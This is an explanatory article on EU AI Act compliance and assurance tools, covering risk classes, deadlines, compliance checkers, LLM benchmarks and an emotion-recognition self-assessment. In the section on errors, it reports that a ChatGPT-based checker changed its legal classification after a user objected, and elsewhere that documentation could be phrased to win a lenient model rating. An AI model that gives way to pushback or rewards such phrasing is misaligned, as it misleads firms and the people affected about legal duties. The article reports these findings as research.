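# AI assurance tools and compliance with the EU AI Act

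## What the AI Act requires and what assurance tools do

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added rules for large language models and similar technology. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if their systems produce output that people use there.

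Much of the Act concerns proof of compliance. For example, once the relevant rules apply, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to keep a file showing how it built and tested the software, sign a declaration that the software meets the law, and continue collecting data about it after the sale. AI assurance produces this kind of proof by measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The four kinds of assurance tools are testing, auditing, certification and monitoring.

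The provider has most of the duties to produce evidence. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### Which systems the Act covers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, sorts AI systems into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. General-purpose models have separate rules.

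At the top of the scale, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Assurance tools are of little use for most of these bans, because no test result makes a practice like social scoring lawful. They matter more for the newest ban, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An ordinary image generator can fall under this ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so the provider needs evidence that its safeguards work.

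Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can fall into this category in two ways, one of which is to have a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It includes software that filters job applications and software that scores exams. A provider can exempt a listed system from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

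The other route to high-risk status is Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws on goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. In 2026 the EU narrowed this route. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The EU also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the machinery law itself will contain the AI requirements.

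Transparency duties apply to certain systems whatever their level of risk. Providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Act places almost no requirements on most other AI systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and become part of many systems. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations.

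### When the rules apply

The rules take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has changed several of the dates. This amending law is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the regulation's notes list the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

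| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (fines for their providers from 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties and most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
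| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Without the Omnibus, the Annex III duties would have applied from August 2026 and the Annex I duties from August 2027. Legislators postponed them mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, a provider that gathers evidence for a high-risk system is preparing for duties that do not yet apply.

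Some providers will be exempt for longer. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without a new assessment, unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fair number of the high-risk systems in use in 2028 could therefore have no AI Act file. However, software changes often, so some systems may lose the exemption.

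### The duties that call for evidence

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the full text of the Act with the changes marked. Twelve of the Act's articles matter most for assurance, including Articles 9 to 17, 43 and 72, which concern high-risk systems.

- Article 9: providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, and must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance.
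- Article 10: providers must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for bias.
- Article 11: providers must draw up technical documentation before sale that demonstrates compliance, and must keep it up to date.
- Article 12: providers must build the system so that it automatically records events in logs.
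- Article 13: providers must give deployers instructions that include the system's tested accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it.
- Article 14: providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and can override or stop it.
- Article 15: providers must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life.
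- Article 17: providers must run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities.
- Article 43: providers must put the system through a conformity assessment before they sell it or put it into service.
- Article 50: providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way that is as effective and robust as is technically feasible.
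- Article 55: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.
- Article 72: providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

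An inspector could check some of these requirements quickly, such as whether logs exist. Others require judgement, and competent statisticians might disagree about whether data are "sufficiently representative". The Act is stricter about documentation than about performance. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and the provider must keep the documentation for ten years. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any kind of system.

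### The product-safety model

This arrangement follows a method that the EU has long used for physical goods. Legislators write the requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and cited in the Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Before the product goes on sale, a conformity assessment checks it against the requirements. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

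After a system is sold, the provider monitors it, and market surveillance authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. These authorities are the public bodies that check products already on the market. For high-risk AI, they can see the documentation and data sets and, on a reasoned request, the source code.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, and verify that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The CE marking on hiring software will therefore mean that the provider has checked its own compliance, though many buyers will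 probably assume it means more.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves a notified body as well. A notified body can demand further tests, run its own, and inspect the data sets. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. Internal control involves none of these outside checks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

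A provider must also repeat the conformity assessment if it later changes the system's purpose or makes an unplanned change that affects compliance. A system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in the original technical documentation.

The method suits hazards that an engineer can measure, such as the load at which a cable snaps. The AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Legislators seem to have expected this to be difficult, since the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications on the ground, among others, that the harmonised standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.

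### Four kinds of assurance

The AI Act does not define "assurance", a term that comes from fields such as accounting. Casovan and Güçlütürk's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* uses the British government's definition, under which assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". According to the trade association techUK (2024), measuring means gathering data on how a system works, evaluating means judging its risks and effects against benchmarks or standards, and communicating means reporting the findings inside and outside the organisation. An assurer cannot measure trustworthiness directly but can measure an error rate or compare a procedure with a rule, which makes a stated criterion important.

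Casovan and Güçlütürk also distinguish compliance, which means meeting set rules, from assurance, which is a broader evaluation that builds confidence in a system. The distinction is reasonable, but Güçlütürk works for Holistic AI, which sells assurance products and gains if customers want more than the legal minimum. For the AI Act, the narrower question of compliance is usually the relevant one.

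There is no agreed list of AI assurance techniques. UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI assurance toolkit and techniques* reports a British government list that includes risk assessment, algorithmic impact assessment, bias and compliance audits, and conformity assessment. Four broader kinds of technique cover the evidence the AI Act requires.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and measuring the output. The developer usually does it, sometimes with an outside laboratory. The criterion is a number, such as a maximum error rate, and the result is a score with a report on how the testers obtained it. Adversarial testing is less structured. Testers try to provoke failures and list the weaknesses they find. Tests for bias raise a legal problem, since a tester may need to know people's ethnicity or health, information that data protection law strictly protects. Article 4a of the Act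 allows providers to use such data if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice.

In an audit, the auditor examines documents, data, records and how people actually work, as well as the system's output. An internal team or an outside firm can audit against a law, a standard or the company's own policy, and then reports its findings, often with recommendations. Audits vary widely in depth, so a buyer learns very little from hearing only that a system has been audited. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites research by a forum of regulators which found that larger firms tended to offer audits of a system's whole life cycle, while smaller ones tended to offer more hands-off audits of governance.

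In certification, an outside body assesses a system, or a company's management system, against a published standard or a legal requirement. If it passes, the body issues a certificate that other people can rely on. Under the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The notified body must stay independent, so it must not help design high-risk systems or do consultancy work that would compromise its judgement.

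Monitoring begins when the system goes into use. The provider does most of it, using data from deployers, and compares current performance with the levels it declared at the time of sale. Monitoring produces alerts, trend reports and, after a serious incident, a report to the authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten days if somebody has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the duty applies to providers of Annex III systems.

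| Kind of assurance | Articles it can serve | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 9, 10, 13, 14, 15, 50, 55 | Error rates, bias measurements, records of attempted attacks, checks that marks on AI-generated content survive |
| Auditing | 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 43 | Findings on whether documents, data practices and procedures exist, match the rules and match what staff do |
| Certification | 15 (cybersecurity only), 17, 43 | An outside body's formal decision |
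| Monitoring | 9, 12, 15, 55, 72 | Performance data from real use, incident reports, early signs of decline |

Compliance with Article 14, on human oversight, is especially hard to test. A test of the software alone cannot show whether a busy recruiter will overrule it. The test would have to include recruiters, which costs more and takes longer.

Familiarity with these techniques varies. In a 2024 online survey of 1,347 business leaders in Britain, DSIT found that 94% knew of performance testing and 94% of compliance audits, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 61% of conformity assessments, which are central to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Only 35% had heard of red teaming, another name for adversarial testing. Companies in the EU may be better informed about their own law.

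### Why providers need such tools, and where the argument stops

The argument for assurance tools starts from Article 15 of the Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy. Somebody has to turn that word into a measurement. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a group of jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants, so its accuracy is 90% even though it is useless. A second program rejects 20 of the suitable applicants and accepts 80 of the unsuitable ones. It is right in 80 + 820 = 900 cases, so its accuracy is also 90%. But the first program wrongly rejects 100% of the suitable applicants, while the second wrongly rejects 20%.

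That figure can also hide differences between groups. If half of the suitable applicants are women, and 15 of the 20 people whom the second program wrongly rejects are women, the error rate is 30% for women and 10% for men. A provider who reported only "90% accuracy" would be giving a correct figure that leaves out what matters most to the applicants. Annex IV therefore requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system. Testing tools make such figures quick to produce and easy to repeat, but they cannot determine whether a 20% rate of wrongful rejection is "appropriate". That depends on how much harm is acceptable, which the provider must decide until standards do.

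Documentation is another reason, because a provider must be able to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, possibly years later and after the original engineers have left. According to an independent report that the UK government published, rules on how people should use AI are not enough without "trustworthy information about whether they are following those rules". In DSIT's survey, only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations, and respondents named limited understanding of assurance as one of the main barriers.

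AI systems, or the conditions they are used in, also change after release. A hiring program trained on applications from 2024 may assess applicants poorly in 2028, when they have different qualifications and write their letters with AI. A provider may also update the underlying model. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that generative AI can give different answers to similar inputs even when the system hasn't changed. A single test run is therefore weak evidence of how such a system will behave.

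Providers need evidence that they meet the Act's requirements for results and procedures, but no article obliges them to use a commercial tool. A company with a capable statistician, free software and disciplined record-keeping could meet the testing duty in Article 9, and under internal control no outsider has to approve its methods in advance. Smaller firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

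Buying an assurance tool does not give a provider legal protection, because a vendor's badge or dashboard score creates no presumption that a system complies. That presumption arises only from following harmonised standards or specifications adopted by the Commission, and in a few narrow cases such as holding a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme. According to the recitals of the EU's amending regulation, even the official codes of practice for general-purpose models do not create it. A private tool may help a provider comply, but the provider still has to defend the result.

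Vendors have lacked settled criteria for assurance. Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI told ICAEW in early 2025 that more assurers were probably working out what to do than doing it, and asked, "What are we actually assuring for or against?" Six months later, ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) still described the meaning of good-quality assurance as an open question. The first harmonised standard under the Act, published in October 2026, settles that question only for quality management.

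### The size of the market

The most detailed estimate of the AI assurance market covers Britain, which is outside the EU, though British firms that sell in the EU must follow the Act. The consultancy Frontier Economics, working for DSIT, counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in 2024, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Only 84 of these firms are specialists, and they account for £0.36 billion of the gross value added. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. ICAEW's article reports the £1.01 billion as revenue, which is normally larger than gross value added.

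DSIT also expects the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years. The market would have to grow about 18% a year for eleven years from £1.01 billion in 2024, which is a bold extrapolation for such a young industry. The department has an interest in the figure because its job includes promoting the sector. The responsible minister wrote of creating a "world-leading AI assurance market" in the foreword to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. ICAEW, which passed the estimates on to its members, calls the market a considerable opportunity for accountants.

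## Online compliance checkers

The simplest tools for complying with the AI Act are online checkers, which are websites and chatbots that take a company's description of its AI system and list the duties that apply, usually for free. A few also compare the company's documents with the Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined twelve of these tools and concluded that they are suitable only for early orientation.

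### How a checker works

Most checkers are multiple-choice questionnaires that use prewritten rules to convert the user's answers into a risk class and a list of duties. Some chatbots instead use a language model to classify the system from the user's description in ordinary words.

Take a company that sells software for screening CVs. The software learned from past hiring decisions, gives each applicant a score and shows recruiters the twenty highest. A careful questionnaire would lead the company through these steps:

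1. Is the software an AI system? The Act's definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations, so it is.
2. What is the company's role? It sells its own software, so it is the provider.
3. Does one of the bans apply? The software reads CVs and does not, for example, infer employees' emotions from video, so none does.
4. Does Annex I or Annex III list this use? Annex III does, since its entry on job applications includes CV screening, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.
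5. Does an exception in Article 6(3) apply? None does, for the reasons below.
6. What follows? The software is high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 the company has the provider's duties, from risk management to post-market monitoring.

The difficult part is the exceptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, and preparing for a later assessment. Scoring applicants goes further than these tasks. In one of its published examples, the European Commission refuses the exceptions to a similar recruitment system because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences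 the decision.

The company would fail on another ground, because profiling rules out any exception. In EU data protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. Software probably can't score applicants without doing this. Software that only removed duplicate applications might qualify for an exception, but not if it also predicted how long each applicant would stay in the job.

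A checker's result depends on the answers the user enters. Classification is based on the system's intended purpose, which, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), includes what the provider has written in sales materials and technical documentation. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its marketing promotes the product for hiring, but a questionnaire doesn't check the marketing. The criteria also require judgement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as often abstract, which leaves part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer.

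### What the checkers cover

Tao and colleagues searched for the tools as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of customised versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and kept the 12 that were publicly available, performed an actual assessment, had a reasonable number of users and followed the Act's final text instead of an early draft. Companies run six of the 12, non-profits and academics run two each, and an individual developer and the European Commission run one each. The most popular, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

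Eight of the tools are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two are technical tools that analyse evidence. One of the technical tools compares a model's documentation with the Act, and the other, COMPL-AI, scores the behaviour of language models.

Two annotators then separately recorded which of 18 articles each tool covered and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Tao and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed. For a selection of these articles, the table shows how many tools of each type cover each one.

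| Subject | Questionnaires (of 8) | Chatbots (of 2) | Technical tools (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Transparency towards the public (Article 50) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Overview of providers' duties (Article 16) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
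| Logs (Article 12) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The questionnaires are mostly classification tools. They can establish that CV-screening software is high-risk, but seven of the eight cover none of Articles 9 to 15, which set out most of what the provider must then do. This is partly because a few multiple-choice questions cannot reveal whether training data are representative. The chatbots' full marks in most rows are less impressive than they look, because a chatbot can mention almost any article if the user asks about it. The study's 18 articles also leave out quality management (Article 17), conformity assessment (Article 43) and post-market monitoring (Article 72), which are among the duties that demand the most evidence.

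Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight checkers, which produced 48 reports. The cases were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. One checker's reports averaged 46 words and another's 1,023. All eight checkers gave a risk class and some duties, but only four established whether the user was a provider or a deployer. This is a serious gap because a recruiter who only uses CV-screening software could receive a list of duties that belong to the company that built it.

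The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". In the CV-screening reports, the share ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the checker. Some of this caution is justified, because the answer often depends on facts the user has not supplied, and counting hedges does not show which ones are evasive. A better report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the result. Words like "must" and "should" appeared in 220 sentences, but only 52 contained an instruction the user could carry out. Most of the rest restated a legal duty.

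### Errors and disagreements

Tao and colleagues give examples which show that serious errors happen, but they do not give an error rate. They decided against setting a correct legal answer for every case because the answer can depend on detailed facts. They also do not report how often the eight questionnaires put the same case in the same class, though somebody else could count this from the 48 reports they have published.

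The EU AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies only to law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The TÜV Risk Navigator, a questionnaire, left out that limit and classed any real-time biometric identification as prohibited. A company with a lawful private use could continue only by answering, incorrectly, that it did not use the technology. A competing questionnaire from the company TRAIL included the limit. None of the twelve tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

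The chatbots' answers can change with the underlying model or when a user objects. EU AI Act Insight, a customised version of ChatGPT, classed a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Given the same prompt on GPT-5, it correctly classed the system as high-risk. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The second answer was better, but a user who wants a lenient result could keep objecting until the chatbot gives one.

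Checkers can also go out of date. Tao and colleagues examined their initial set in September 2025, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and added a ban. A checker that nobody has updated since could still give our CV-screening company a deadline of August 2026.

Two other studies measured errors, though for different tools. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that looks up passages of the Act before it classifies a system. On 339 invented systems, its F1 score for the high-risk class was 0.85. F1 combines the share of high-risk systems a tool finds with the share of its high-risk labels that are correct. A tool that missed about one in seven high-risk systems, and got about one in seven of its high-risk labels wrong, would score roughly 0.85. Real cases are probably harder, because a language model wrote each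 description to fit a risk class chosen beforehand.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), a study for the German company regenold, tested newer assistants with 110 questions about the Act. Five purpose-built assistants and three general-purpose systems answered the questions, and another language model marked the answers against the researchers' criteria. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with a simple search of source texts, answered 89.4% of the questions fully correctly. The best purpose-built assistant reached 90.3% and the worst 62.7%. Only two of the five purpose-built assistants beat all the general-purpose systems on an overall score that also counted references, brevity and speed. About 50 organisations were invited to take part, so the makers of weaker products may well have stayed away.

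Almost every answer sounded professional, including the wrong ones (99.2% of the judgements on tone were passes). A small company without a lawyer is therefore unlikely to recognise a poor assistant from its answers. But the better assistants generally stood by their answers when a simulated user suggested that they might be wrong, which is some progress on the chatbot that gave way to an objection.

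The question with the most failures was whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for an Annex III use is high-risk. The marking criteria required a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgements were fails, typically because the assistant answered "not necessarily". But such a system is still high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" seems the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues accept that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference, which shows that even specialists have trouble writing marking criteria for risk classification.

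### Language models as readers of documentation

Once a company knows that its system is high-risk, it needs to know whether its technical documentation meets the Act's requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge this. Companies publish almost no AI Act documentation, so the test uses 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, written by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini.

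The model first invented systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam supervision. For each system and each of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15), it planned how the system would comply with or violate the article, then wrote an excerpt that followed the plan. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

Six people with legal training, including students, graduates and qualified lawyers, labelled the excerpts. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The median rating for how realistic the excerpts were was 4 out of 5. Agreement on compliance was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For one excerpt on risk management in credit scoring, the three compliance ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

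Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the median human rating using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, weighted so that large differences count more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.863, and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 reached 0.849. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624. It rated compliance higher than the experts did in 54% of cases and lower in only 2%. Leniency is more dangerous than harshness in a compliance tool, because a company that receives a good rating has no reason to look further. Instructing another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall.

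The best models' agreement with the experts is not comparable with the experts' lower agreement with each other. The models were compared with the median of three expert ratings, which smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than any single expert's rating. There seem to be no published AIReg-Bench results for 2026 models. Newer models may score higher, but the experts' disagreement limits how much a higher score could mean.

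A high score would in any case be weak evidence about the AI systems that the documents describe, because AIReg-Bench contains only text and no actual systems. Two companies could submit the same page, reporting that they tested their hiring software on 50,000 applications and found equal error rates for men and women, when one ran the test and the other made it up. A lawyer or language model with only the page to go on would have to give both the same rating. Telling the companies apart would require examining the test records or running the software.

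The violations in AIReg-Bench are also easier to find than many real ones, because the text has to contain some sign of them for the experts to label. A real provider may not know that its data are unrepresentative, or may choose to leave this out of its documentation. Marino and colleagues add that developers could learn to phrase their documentation so that a language model rates it as compliant. Automated reading is therefore best at finding gaps, such as a missing section on human oversight. It can help a provider examine its documentation under internal control, but it cannot verify that the design process matches the documentation.

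### First guidance for small firms

The strongest argument for online checkers is their low price. Marino and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 that a compliance assessment could take two and a half days and cost €7,500 for each AI system, which is a lot for a firm with five employees. A free questionnaire can at least alert such a firm that hiring software is on the high-risk list. Many firms have no high-risk systems, and a short answer may be enough for the maker of a spam filter. It would also be unfair to fault a tool for not assessing data quality when it only promises to classify risk.

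The law firm Reed Smith points out that the Act obliges the AI Office to provide "easy to use information" for all operators. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, which is still in beta, is part of the response to this obligation. The Czech Telecommunication Office warns that the checker's results are neither legal advice nor the Commission's official position, and recommends consulting a lawyer before acting on them.

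A checker's mistake is more serious when it wrongly tells a firm that its product is exempt, because the firm may then do nothing until an authority or a rejected applicant complains. If the checker wrongly labels the product high-risk, the firm will probably pay for advice and discover the mistake. It would be sensible for a small firm to try two or three checkers, keep a record of its answers, and see a lawyer if the results differ or if the product evaluates people in any way.

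## A self-assessment of an emotion recognition system

A provider that wants better evidence than a well-written file has to run its system and measure the results. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, did this with software that guesses people's emotions from their faces. They assessed the software against two of the six areas in a published catalogue of criteria, improved it and assessed it again. The improved version passed in both areas, but the pass has no legal effect under the AI Act.

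### The system and the catalogue

The software is part of RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor stands in front of an interactive film while a webcam records their face, and the plot changes according to the emotion the software detects. The installation originally used an open-source program called EmoPy. Autischer and colleagues had assessed EmoPy in earlier work and found several shortcomings, but they could only list them because nobody maintained the program any more. For the new study, they rebuilt it from its documentation as EmoTorch. They accept that the copy may behave differently from the original in unusual cases.

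The criteria came from the AI Assessment Catalog, a free questionnaire by Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute that also tests AI systems for clients, according to its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first judges how much risk the system poses in each dimension, then gathers technical data and documents to argue that it meets each criterion. The institute wrote the catalogue with the AI Act in mind but finished it before legislators settled the final text.

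Several dimensions were rated medium risk. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for the others. The omission of data protection is notable because the installation films its visitors.

### What the tests found

The first version of EmoTorch sorted faces into four emotions: anger, fear, calm and surprise. The researchers trained and checked it on 20,940 images from two public collections, and it was right 53.88% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the model seems to have learned something, but its accuracy looks mediocre.

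Further tests showed that the model could barely tell the emotions apart even when it picked the right one, a problem that was not visible from the accuracy figure. The model gives each of four emotions a score, the scores add up to 100%, and the emotion with the highest score becomes the answer. That highest score, or confidence, was only about 27%, when four equal scores would be 25% each. The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly the scores are spread. It was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). A small change in the lighting might therefore have been enough to change the model's answer. EmoPy's documentation reported accuracy and common mix-ups between emotions, so someone who read only the documentation would have missed this problem.

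At first, the researchers couldn't assess fairness because the images came without information on race, gender or age. They then used FairFace, a program that estimates these traits from a photograph, and found that white people and the middle age groups dominated the data.

They then rebuilt the model with over 300,000 adjustable parameters, up from about 1,700. They added a third collection of faces, which brought the total to 23,630 original images, or 259,930 with altered copies. Some copies were darker, blurred or noisy, and others had bars across the head to imitate headscarves, caps and strands of hair. The researchers also halved the number of calm faces and gave rarer emotions more weight in training.

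| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.386) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | not measured | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | not measured | 45.61% |
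| Accuracy on blurred images | not measured | 54.89% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved version meets the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. The model is clearly better, but its pass is less convincing. For reliability, they required at least 60% accuracy but did not explain where this figure came from, although Article 9 of the Act requires thresholds to suit the system's purpose. The accuracy figures for the two versions also come from different sets of images, so part of the improvement may be due to easier images.

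The researchers also count the higher confidence as an improvement, but a good model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The first version was underconfident. If the two figures cover the same images, the new model is overconfident by about ten points, since its confidence is 78.7% and its accuracy is 68.19%.

The verdict on fairness is harder to accept. The researchers write that the gaps between groups are within acceptable bounds in all the categories they tested, yet accuracy for people aged 70 or over is more than 22 points below that of younger people, and well under their own 60% minimum. They call this a known limitation, explaining that they could not find more pictures of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They say it would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. Accepting the limitation is reasonable for an art installation,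 but an accurate verdict would be a pass with an exception for older visitors. The researchers also accept a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups without giving a criterion for what is acceptable.

Accuracy here also means that the system's output matches the label on a picture. The tests cannot show whether the person pictured felt angry or afraid, because a frightened person may not look frightened.

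The catalogue was more useful as a list of things to fix. To answer its questions on fairness, the researchers had to find out who was in their data, and answering the catalogue's questions during development produced much of the documentation. They recommend it to developers as preparation for the legal procedure. They also note that they assessed their own system and that an independent assessor would have provided additional validation.

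### From a legal requirement to a test

The catalogue's reliability dimension overlaps with Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but does not specify which tests a provider should run. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), by researchers at public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a list of concrete checks.

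The researchers first sorted the requirements under eleven headings. Seven come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission before the Act, and include human oversight and technical robustness. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They then split each heading into smaller requirements and searched standards, an auditors' manual and the scientific literature for ways to check them.

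Each check is either a control, in which an assessor confirms that a procedure or safeguard exists, or a test, in which somebody measures how the system behaves. The researchers also note whether a check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The table shows their seven checks for Article 15 and compares them with what Autischer and colleagues reported.

| Smaller requirement | Check | Type | Reported for EmoTorch? |
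|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing with extreme loads or unusual cases | Test | Partly, with dark, blurred and covered faces |
| Resilience and reliability | Detecting changes in the incoming data | Test | No |
| Resilience and reliability | Causing faults on purpose under realistic conditions | Test | No |
| Resilience and reliability | Backup components | Control | No |
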